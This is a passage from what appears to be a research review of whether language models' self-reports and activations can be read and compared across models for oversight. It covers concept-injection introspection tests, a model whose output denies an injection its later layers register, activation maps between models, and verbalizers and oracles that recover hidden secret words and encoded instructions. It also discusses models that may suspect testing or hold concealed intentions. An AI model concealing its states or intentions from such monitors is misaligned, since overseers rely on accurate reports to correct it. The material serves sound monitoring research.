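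Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a grounded report can still be false. The experimenter inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response, as though the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But if the experimenter had also injected the "bread" vector into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its intentions depended on its earlier activations, as a grounded report should, but it was wrong about who wrote the word.

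### Differences between models

Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other Claude models, more capable ones did not reliably do better. Models with only pretraining often claimed injections that had not happened, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted false positives. Some variants trained to avoid refusals also had many false positives. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found that models detected injections best when they spoke as the assistant that post-training creates, with no false positives across a range of prompts.

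Results from open models are less clear, partly because injection can push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found that Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" more often. But *Introspection or entropy?*, which repeats the experiment on open models, reports that injection also makes "yes" a more likely answer to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) attributes yes-or-no detection in Llama 3.1 8B to the same general shift towards "yes".

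A bare "yes" is weak evidence unless the researchers also report the model's answers to unrelated questions. Requiring the model to name the concept is a stricter test, and some models fail it completely. In *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b*, strong injections made the model name the concept reliably, but the rest of its reply was nonsense. Testing more closely spaced strengths near the point where this began produced no reply that met Lindsey's full standard.

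### The objection from privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that tests of this kind must meet two conditions to establish introspection in a strong sense. The test must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it using only the input the model received. It must also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as "someone has altered my normal state".

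Privileged access is not enough by their standard, because everything a model does uses its activations. A model that classifies a film review as positive is reading out an internal state, but few people would call that introspection. They also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. The rule would reliably detect injections without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

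Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to tests in which a model learns to predict labels derived from its own activations. In one test, by Ji-An and colleagues, the model receives a series of sentences about everyday conduct, each labeled by which side of a dividing line the model's activation fell on when it read the sentence. The model then predicts the labels of new sentences. Ji-An and colleagues took success as evidence that the model can monitor its activations.

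A classifier given only the sentence's word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In another version, the dividing line came from a classifier trained to spot unethical conduct. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training that classifier, the dividing line no longer matched anything in the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the most common answer.

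They found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where a model predicts how strongly it holds a remembered fact (the capital of France is Paris) against a false claim in the prompt (it is Rome). Llama 3 70B's predictions were 46% accurate and Gemma 3 27B's were 48% accurate. Classifiers given only the subject and the false answer (here, "France" and "Rome") reached 50% and 57%. An overseer gains nothing from a self-report that an outsider could have worked out from the prompt.

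Concept injection meets the first condition, because the input text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues object that it doesn't meet the second. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which of them the model detected.

To separate the two, the researchers added a "gaslighting" condition, in which they tell the model "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt but don't alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced the Claude pattern, detecting injections at a fair rate with few false alarms, but both also often classed the gaslighting trials as injections. This version of the test is a little unfair, because the models could choose only between an injected thought and no interference, and telling a model that it is obsessed with something is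 interference in some sense.

The stronger evidence comes from a version of the test that offered prompt manipulation as a third answer. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the Claude pattern but failed when given three options. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude itself because outsiders can't alter its activations. They conclude that success on the original test doesn't establish introspection, but they don't claim that the models lack it.

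The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" should mean. Overseers don't have to settle that, but they do need to know which states a report distinguishes. A smoke alarm responds to smoke from burnt toast as well as from house fires, and it is useful as long as nobody assumes that every alarm means a fire. Similarly, these models may report "injected" when they are responding to something like "unusual". If so, a common form should record the less specific term.

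### A denial that the activations contradict

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for signs that a model can detect an injected concept without saying so in its reply. They used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model with 64 layers. A model stores intermediate results for text it has already read so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The researchers changed the procedure by injecting a concept only while Qwen stored these results for a short opening exchange with fixed wording. They then stopped the injection and asked Qwen whether it had detected a thought in its previous message. Because the text was identical in every trial and the injection was off while Qwen answered, any effect had to come from the stored results.

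Qwen's answers gave almost no sign that it had detected the injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then used the logit lens, which takes the model's final step, where an activation is turned into a choice of word, and applies it to activations at earlier layers. This gives a rough picture of what the model would answer if it stopped there. A signal of the injection appeared at around layer 48, well after the layers where they had injected the concept, and was strongest at layers 58 to 62. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, just before the answer.

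A report can therefore contradict information available inside the model. Qwen's output denied an injection even though its later layers contained evidence of one, and someone reading only the transcript would have concluded that Qwen can't detect injections.

When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added to the prompt a document explaining how earlier internal states can reach later ones, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without an injection, it rose only to 0.8%.

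Two other prompts complicate the conclusion that accurate information helps a model to report accurately. When the researchers gave Qwen the same document but told it, falsely, that they had fine-tuned its weights, it distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one with 84% accuracy, compared with 70% under the true description. In effect, Qwen was agreeing that the researchers had fine-tuned it when they had actually injected a concept. Accuracy also reached 84% when they replaced the document with meaningless filler text and asked, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?"

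The effect of the document also differed between models. Accuracy here is the average of the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, so guessing gives 50%:

| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama said "yes" on 97% of trials without an injection. An overseer who used one careful prompt on every model would have improved the reports from Qwen and ruined those from Llama. The results in the table may also explain why Singh and colleagues found no detection in Qwen2.5 72B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also saw little detection without a document, but accuracy was between 79% and 94% with each of the five documents they tried, including one about gardening.

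It is still uncertain why the signal fades before the answer. Post-training may teach models not to claim unusual abilities, pretraining may include too little text in which a machine reports on its own states, or models may default to "no" on unfamiliar questions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test these explanations, but they cite evidence from Macar and colleagues that favours the post-training explanation. Suppressing the activation pattern behind refusals in Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

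One weakness of the study is that injection also shifted the answers to some control questions. It barely affected plain factual ones, but it moved the answers to questions that Qwen often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also accept that a trace of the concept could persist in the activations without the model recognising it. In reply to Singh and colleagues, they say that they don't claim to have shown second-order monitoring, and that it is an open question whether their signal would distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt.

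### Gate heads and router heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, partly explain how a model can hold information about an injection without reporting it. They gave small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one token or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the affected token or with "none". A general push towards "yes" doesn't help the model choose an answer, since it favours no particular label.

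On average, Qwen named the right token in 54% of injection trials, Llama in 44% and Gemma in 66%. Guessing among the ten tokens would give 10%. The researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary round, so these rates would be lower for concepts in general. The format of the labels also had a large effect. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

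Zou and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the middle layers of each model, they found 32 "gate heads" (3% to 4% of the total) that influence whether the model reports an injection at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which token the model names.

To test this division of labour, the researchers copied the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one token and the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another. The models named the token from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the token from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal output, the models mostly answered "none", even though the router heads still supplied a location. The same mechanism might explain Qwen's denials in *Latent Introspection*,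 but nobody has checked whether the same heads are involved.

Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues by arguing that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on text already written, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. They also show that random vectors of the same size don't let the models find the right token, so the models aren't just responding to the size of the disturbance. This evidence still doesn't meet the stricter standard, because a row of ten simple detectors could also point to the disturbed token. They also didn't include a gaslighting prompt. Their closest control put the concept's name in the text at one of the ten positions, which is a much milder manipulation.

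### Shiller's replications

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews the first year of this research and repeats the existing experiments on a wide range of models. It also examines how much trained denials of having mental states affect the models' answers, and how much of the evidence can be explained without introspection. Shiller calls the overall results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it.

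The most plausible candidates for real introspection are company models whose activations outsiders can't alter. Shiller argues that open models produce similar results for less interesting reasons, so it is now up to researchers inside the companies to show that their models are different. That seems right, and it matters for a shared vocabulary because outside evaluators and regulators can't currently run the one test that would show whether a Claude or GPT report is grounded. They would have to rely on the developer's own results.

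### Measuring what a report loses

Researchers can measure the information in a report by how much it reduces the reader's uncertainty about the state. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose a model is always in one of four equally likely states: nothing notable is happening, it is unsure of its answer, it suspects a test, or it has noticed a faulty tool. Identifying the exact state takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Now suppose the model must report its state on a form with two boxes, and it ticks "normal" for the first two states and "unusual" for the other two. Either answer leaves two equally likely states, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the report carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is the most any two-box form can carry.

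If the model also ticks the wrong box one time in ten, the overseer has some doubt about every report, because nothing marks the wrong ones. That doubt costs

−(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

and leaves about 0.53. An error rate of 10% has removed nearly half of what the form could carry, and about three quarters of the original 2 bits is now gone.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the same measure to test whether Qwen's activations showed which of nine concepts they had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of the concepts, shuffled it between trials, and used the logit lens to see which number the model favoured at layer 62. Perfect identification would yield log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. They recovered 0.61 bits without the document on introspection and 1.05 bits with it. These figures describe activations near the end of the model, not its answers, and the information dropped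 again in the last layers.

The 1.05 bits are also spread very unevenly across concepts. Qwen favoured "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where that was the right answer, but also in many where it wasn't, and it almost never favoured "bread". The researchers left out the option "no injection" when they calculated these figures, so they show which concept the model favoured, but not whether it would have reported one.

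Comparisons between models can mislead even when every report is accurate. Suppose a second model has the same four states as the first, just as often, and fills in the same form without mistakes, but also counts being unsure of its answer as "unusual", which the first does not. Its reports carry about 0.81 bits, not much less than the first model's. But it ticks "unusual" three quarters of the time, and the first model ticks it half the time. An overseer who compared the totals would wrongly conclude that unusual states are 50% more common in the second model.

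Measuring the information in each model's reports separately would not reveal the problem. A third model that swapped the two boxes on every form would still score a full bit, since anyone who knew about the swap could work out the correct answer from every report. To find such a mismatch, overseers would have to compare what the models report when they are in the same state. Concept injection doesn't show when two models are in the same state, because researchers build each model's concept vectors from that model's own activations.

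## Can one model's activations be mapped onto another's?

If researchers could reliably translate between two models' activations, an overseer could find the pattern in Llama that goes with suspecting a test and look for its counterpart in Qwen, without relying on the words either model uses. Researchers could also tell when two models are in the same state, which concept injection does not let them do.

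Two models' activations can't be compared number by number. Llama 3.1 8B computes 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer and Qwen3 4B computes 2,560, so many of Llama's numbers have no counterpart by position. The comparison would fail even between models of equal width, because the axes are arbitrary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) explains why. Suppose an engineer scrambles every activation at one layer with a reversible matrix and builds the reverse operation into the layers that follow. The model still writes exactly the same text, but the numbers in its activations are completely different. In practice, the models studied in the paper rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it, which rules out scrambles that stretch some directions more than others but still allows any rotation.

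Activations also differ greatly in length between models. At the layers compared in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), a typical activation has a length of about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, 40 in Qwen3.5 9B and 40,000 in Gemma 3 12B.

### Fitting a map on shared inputs

The simplest repair is to have both models read the same texts and look for a linear map from one set of activations to the other. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 short texts from Wikipedia, recorded each model's activation at the last token, and fitted

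activation in B ≈ M × (activation in A) + offset

where M is a matrix of weights. They chose M by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error while penalising large weights.

A stricter method, the orthogonal Procrustes map, allows only rotations and reflections. First subtract each model's average activation, so that both sets are centred on zero. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' centred activations for the same input i, the aim is to find the rotation R that minimises the total of ‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖². The solution takes two steps:

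1. Add up the products bᵢaᵢᵀ over all the inputs and factor the resulting matrix as UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition). U and V contain directions, and Σ contains the strength of the match along each pair of directions.
2. Discard the strengths and keep the directions: R = UVᵀ.

Here is an example with two models whose activations have only two numbers each:

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
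| Rave review | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Hostile review | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Formal memo | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Casual message | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

A high first number means that the text is positive in A but casual in B. Adding up the products gives a matrix with rows (0, −2) and (8, 0), whose strengths are 8 and 2. Replacing both strengths with 1 gives the map, a quarter turn with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Suppose a warm, formal letter of recommendation that neither model has seen has activation (1, 1) in A. The map sends it to (−1, 1), which is the position for a positive, formal text in B.

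If B had stored sentiment on a larger scale, with the rave review at (0, 6), the rotated vector would point in the right direction but be too short. An unconstrained linear map could stretch that axis to fit. The formula also works when the models have different widths, but it then rotates only the part of the space it can match.

### Is there a shared structure to find?

A fitting procedure always returns a map between two models' activations, even if the models have nothing in common. The hope that they do share something goes back largely to 2024, when Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models grow more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even across text and images, because they all model the same world.

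Two kinds of measure supported the hypothesis. Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the models' full tables of similarities between inputs. Local measures count how many of the ten inputs closest to a given input are the same in both models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size inflates the global scores. When activations have many dimensions compared with the number of inputs, even unrelated models appear somewhat similar. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that the pairing between models meant nothing, repeated the whole analysis many times, and took the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded as the new zero:

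calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (maximum − threshold), or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold

An observed score of 0.6 thus shrinks to 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. Across 204 pairings of a language model with an image model, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

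Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) criticize this correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the growth in CKA, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they are local or global.

Another objection is that similarity may come from the models' shared design rather than from anything they learned. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models had a CKA similarity of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 of trained ones. The similarity among trained models was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model computes its answer. If that holds generally, it is a problem for overseers, who care most about what a model does with the input.

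Murphy and Brostow's results are more encouraging. For each word, they computed the direction in a layer's activations that most increases a model's tendency to write that word, immediately or later. They compared how 1,456 of these directions are arranged in 23 language models from five families, using a version of CKA that corrects for width. Similarity between families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Shared design accounts for a good part of this similarity. When they replaced the middle of ten models with untrained layers and kept only the trained step that turns activations into words, similarity was still 0.57. Training adds about 0.21 to that. The measure also covers how activations affect output, not just how models process input.

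*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to treating similar representations as evidence of a single underlying reality. Overseers don't need to resolve that dispute, since a map between Llama's activations and Qwen's would be useful whatever the reason it worked.

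### When a concept must translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when translation is guaranteed. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about the same observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy a condition the paper calls mediation: it must account for everything the observations have in common, so that for someone who knows the latent, one observation gives no further information about another.

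Alice's latent is "natural" if it also meets a redundancy condition, meaning that each observation alone is enough to work out the latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Either of two well-separated chunks of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about the other.

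Their main theorem is that Alice can be sure of computing her latent from Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. The proof starts from the fact that either chunk reveals the temperature, so the chunks share that information. Bob's latent also mediates, so it must contain all the information the chunks share. It therefore fixes the temperature, even if Bob has no concept of temperature. In the other direction, Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his latent, because each trivially mediates. Alice's latent must then be computable from either chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition.

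If the conditions hold only approximately, with a little uncertainty left over (measured in bits), the translation is also correct up to a little uncertainty.

The topic of a long news article is fairly close to a natural latent, since almost any paragraph reveals it. Two models that predict the article about equally well should therefore both contain something that determines its topic. The theorem doesn't imply that the translation is linear or provide a way to find it, and real models don't make identical predictions. The bigger limitation for overseers is that the theorem covers only latents behind observations that both agents share. Whether Qwen is unsure of an answer is a fact about Qwen that the article doesn't contain, so the theorem doesn't imply that Llama's activations contain it. Such states might still correspond because the models had similar training, but this would have to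 be tested.

### Moving probes and steering vectors

The practical test of a map is to use it to transfer something useful from one model to another. Researchers have mostly transferred probes, which read a property from activations, and steering vectors, like the one Dadfar added to Llama's activations.

Early successes were mainly between models of the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved a probe from a very small model to one about twice its size, where it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. It also took vectors that switch the language of a reply in Gemma 2 2B and moved them to Gemma 2 9B. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of separate features, did not transfer without further training. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) likewise uses a linear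 map to steer large models with vectors from small ones. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion version. The researchers fitted the map between these models using only the vectors that each model uses to choose its next word, without running any text through the models.

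Transfer between families is a harder test. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words for each of 56 model pairings and tested it on 300 others. They took a word's vector from one model, rotated it, added it to the other model, and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words shifted. They compared these shifts with those produced by the receiving model's own vector for the same word. The correlation was 0.78 at a middle layer and 0.72 at a late one. The best unconstrained linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlation was about 92% as high. This is impressive for such a restricted map, but the vectors stood for single words such as "elephant".

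Sadeghi and Becker transferred both probes and steering vectors between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and found that the two need maps in opposite directions. A steering vector is a change to A's activations, so M, which maps A to B, can convert it into a change to B's. A probe reads A's activations, so using it on B requires a map from B to A that first translates B's activations into A's terms. Probes that they transferred to Gemma in the wrong way did little better than chance.

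A probe's score is how often it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For truthfulness and sentiment, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the margin above chance that B's own probe had. If B's own probe scores 0.96, for example, a carried probe would score roughly 0.89. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of B's own vector, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The two percentages measure different things, and on another scale steering did worse in only 9 of the 12. Still, a map seems to preserve a probe's accuracy better than a steering vector's effect.

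Their third concept, "unknown", is the closest to an internal state. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions six times each, allowing "I don't know" as a reply. A question counted as unknown to a model if none of its six answers was correct, so the labels came from each model's own behaviour. Probes carried from one model to another kept 89% to 96% of their margin, but steering vectors transferred much less well. In cases where Llama had been wrong and unsure, its own vector raised the rate at which it declined to answer by 44 percentage points, while the vectors from Qwen and Gemma raised it by only 13 and 14 points.

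The probe may have done well by detecting that a question was obscure, in which case its result wouldn't show that uncertainty lines up across model families. Questions about obscure films are hard for every model, and the models agreed moderately on which questions they couldn't answer (Cohen's kappa was between 0.56 and 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). That is enough agreement to make this explanation plausible. The "unknown" label also consisted mostly of refusals to answer, which depend partly on how cautious post-training has made each model.

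### The Universal Activation Verbalizer

Researchers can also map one model's activations into a verbalizer built from a different model. Most earlier verbalizers read only the activations of the model they were built from. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one language model, the decoder, to describe activations from several others, the donors.

The main version reads Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 4B as the decoder. An adapter takes one Llama activation of 4,096 numbers and turns it into 64 "soft tokens", lists of 2,560 numbers that Qwen can process as if they were words in its prompt. The decoder never sees the text that Llama was reading. Training has two stages:

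1. The researchers freeze the decoder and train only the adapter. From a single activation, the decoder must reproduce the text that Llama had read up to that point. This stage uses about 469,000 texts, nearly all of 64 tokens or fewer.
2. They train the adapter together with a second small add-on inside the decoder, known as a LoRA, to answer about 951,000 questions on the texts. For a sentence about a village in Normandy, one question is "What country is this place located in?"

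In adapter-only transfer, which takes less compute, the researchers freeze a LoRA they trained with a different donor and train only a new adapter. If this works, the ability to answer questions about activations is in the decoder, and each new donor needs only its own adapter.

They tested the system on 1,500 questions about facts, the gist of a text, and classification-style properties such as its tone. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Identical texts score 1, and poor answers can score below 0. These are the scores for activations from Llama 3.1 8B:

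| Decoder | Classification | Facts | Gist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 0.356 | 0.421 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3 4B, both stages | 0.353 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3 4B, adapter-only transfer | 0.321 | 0.381 | 0.308 | 0.346 |

Replacing Llama's own decoder with a Qwen decoder half its size lowers the overall score by 0.010, and the confidence interval for that difference just reaches zero. Most of the drop is in specific facts. Adapter-only transfer lowers the score by another 0.023. In the other direction, reading Qwen3 4B with a LoRA trained on Llama's activations did not lower the score (0.347, compared with 0.344 for full training). With Qwen3 4B as the decoder, two Gemma models and Yi-1.5 34B also scored between 0.354 and 0.377.

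Small differences in BERTScore don't mean that the descriptions are good. On samples of 50 questions per task, two language models compared the system's answers with the source text. They rated 64% to 70% of the answers about facts as at least partly right on the topic, but only 24% to 30% on the details. For gist, the figures were 8% to 16% on the topic and 4% to 6% on the details. In one failure, the source was about Syria pulling security forces out of several places in Lebanon, but the verbalizer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp to keep out Palestinian refugees.

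In ablations, the researchers removed or replaced one part at a time to see where the answers came from. The unmodified decoder did poorly without an activation, and feeding it the output of a random adapter didn't help. An adapter with only the first stage of training brought a modest improvement. A version that kept the trained LoRA but removed the activation was still weak on facts and gist, as expected, but did much better than the unmodified decoder on classification because it had learned what answers to such questions usually look like.

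This is a warning to overseers about confabulation. "Is the model uncertain?" and "Does it suspect a test?" are more like classification questions than factual ones, because they have few possible answers and some are much more common than others. A verbalizer could answer them plausibly while making little use of the activation. Overseers could check for this easily by comparing its answers with and without the activation.

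The decoder's size also affects the scores more than the choice between Llama's own decoder and Qwen's does. For the same Llama activations, scores ranged from 0.323 with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen decoder to 0.388 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Comparing donors therefore requires using the same decoder for each. Even then, each donor has its own adapter, so a difference between two descriptions could come from the adapters rather than the donors.

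"Universal" refers to the shared decoder, since every donor model needs a separate adapter for each layer. The default adapter has about 241 million trainable parameters, so covering all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 7.7 billion, nearly as many as the model itself has. An overseer could read only one or two layers, and in tests on Qwen3 4B, middle-to-late layers gave the best descriptions. But the overseer would miss any state that shows up only at other layers. A new version of the donor would probably also need new adapters.

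Training compute is less of an obstacle. The researchers store the activations in advance, so they don't have to keep the donor in memory. The second stage took 11.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data with a 4-billion-parameter decoder, compared with 26.5 when a 12-billion-parameter donor was its own decoder.

### Anchors for uncertainty and intention

Researchers fit nearly all of these maps on words or ordinary text, then test only whether the maps preserve the content of that text. Every question in the Universal Activation Verbalizer's test, for instance, can be answered from the source text. High scores are therefore evidence that topics and facts line up across models, but not that intentions or doubts do. For example, two models can understand a sentence about a locked server in the same way even if only one of them plans to break in.

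The two-number example shows how a map can fit perfectly and still fail on such a state. Suppose each model has a third number that records how strongly it suspects a test, and that this number is zero for all four texts. A rotation must send A's third axis to B's third axis, but the texts don't determine whether the sign should flip. Two maps therefore fit equally well, and one of them turns strong suspicion into its opposite. Ridge regression loses the suspicion entirely, because it gives no weight to a direction that never varies in the training texts.

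Real activations vary at least slightly in most directions, so real maps will rarely fail this completely. But Sadeghi and Becker's maps did much worse when the subject and format of the text changed. They explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the receiving model's activations on Wikipedia text, but only 13% to 47% on the reviews and question-answer pairs used for sentiment and truthfulness. The Universal Activation Verbalizer shows a similar weakness. It scored 0.143 on facts after training only on classification and gist questions, compared with 0.361 when training included facts. A verbalizer that was never trained on questions about intentions may therefore be unable to answer them, even if the activations contain the answer.

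To test whether two models' states line up, researchers need pairs of activations, one from each model, recorded when there is independent evidence that both models are in the same state. For states that represent what a text is about, researchers can get a pair by giving both models any text. For uncertainty, the evidence has to come from each model's behaviour, such as how much its answers vary when it gets the same question many times.

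The most informative questions would be ones where the models differ. Suppose Llama gives the same correct answer every time and Qwen's answers are scattered. If a carried probe measures uncertainty, its reading should be low in Llama and high in Qwen, even though both received the same text. If it measures the question's obscurity, its readings should be similar in both. Comparing the readings on such questions guards against a problem Singh and colleagues found in other tests, where the input text alone could predict the label. Given how far the models disagreed in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, several hundred of the 4,000 questions should be like this. Their scores for carried probes cover all the questions together.

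Anchors for intention would take more work. Researchers could privately instruct both models to steer a user towards one product, then run an ordinary conversation and confirm from later behaviour that both models acted on the instruction. They would record activations during the conversation, keeping its text the same with and without the instruction. They would also need to vary the instruction's wording while keeping its goal, and vary the goal while keeping most of the wording. Otherwise the map might succeed by carrying over traces of the instruction's text. Suspicion of being tested is harder still to anchor, because researchers cannot induce it directly and the two models may show it in different ways.

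Probes transfer better than steering vectors, so a good probe reading on these anchors wouldn't be enough to show that the same state is active in both models. Researchers should also add the translated vector to the second model and check that the model then behaves as it does when it enters the state without intervention.

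## Does putting activations into English give a common vocabulary?

Researchers who compare models through maps need a map for every pair, so ten models would need 45. If each model has its own verbalizer and all the verbalizers write English, ten models need only ten verbalizers, and an overseer can compare the descriptions directly. This works only if each description is true of its activation and different verbalizers use the same words for the same states. Researchers have tested the accuracy of the descriptions in several ways but have hardly studied whether different models' verbalizers use words the same way.

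### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers that answer questions. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with an adapter. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers take an activation v from the model under study, scale it to the length of the oracle's own activation h, and add it:

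new activation = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle has no access to the text the model was processing. In some of its million or so training examples, it has to infer the model's instructions, such as what tone to take. In others, it answers a yes-or-no question about the text or reproduces up to 20 tokens from just before or after the activation. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3 8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

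Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that concealed information. Other researchers had fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, a game in which the model hints at a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, although it had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. The best earlier method for reading activations was right 4% of the time. In another test, copies of Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions hidden in an encoded string. The oracle recovered the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

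An overseer can ask every model's oracle the same question, which makes the answers easy to compare. But an oracle can also use the question to guess an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. They asked one oracle why a model had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks as it did, and it gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

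### Natural language autoencoders

The verbalizer that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply to Claude needs no question. It is half of a natural language autoencoder. The other half, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description and has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The researchers train the pair to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the activation h and the rebuilt version ĥ:

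loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To put this on a readable scale, they report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with what they would get by always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss / (loss from guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the reconstructor has a loss of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

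The verbalizer improves through reinforcement learning, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the verbalizer's current text. The loss doesn't require that text to be readable English, or even to relate to what the activation contains. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

The researchers prevent this by teaching the pair to use English before reinforcement learning starts. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ends, then trained both copies on these lists. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that kept the verbalizer close to its initial way of writing.

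Anthropic has also released autoencoders for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Claude's style persists through training, so if all these autoencoders' verbalizers learned to write from Claude's lists, they would use similar wording even if the models had little in common.

### Accuracy of the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests from cases where they could anticipate what an activation contained. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 verbalizer went from 83% to 86% on the classification test. This verbalizer did best on four of the five tests despite having the lowest FVE of the three, so a better reconstruction doesn't reliably mean a more informative description.

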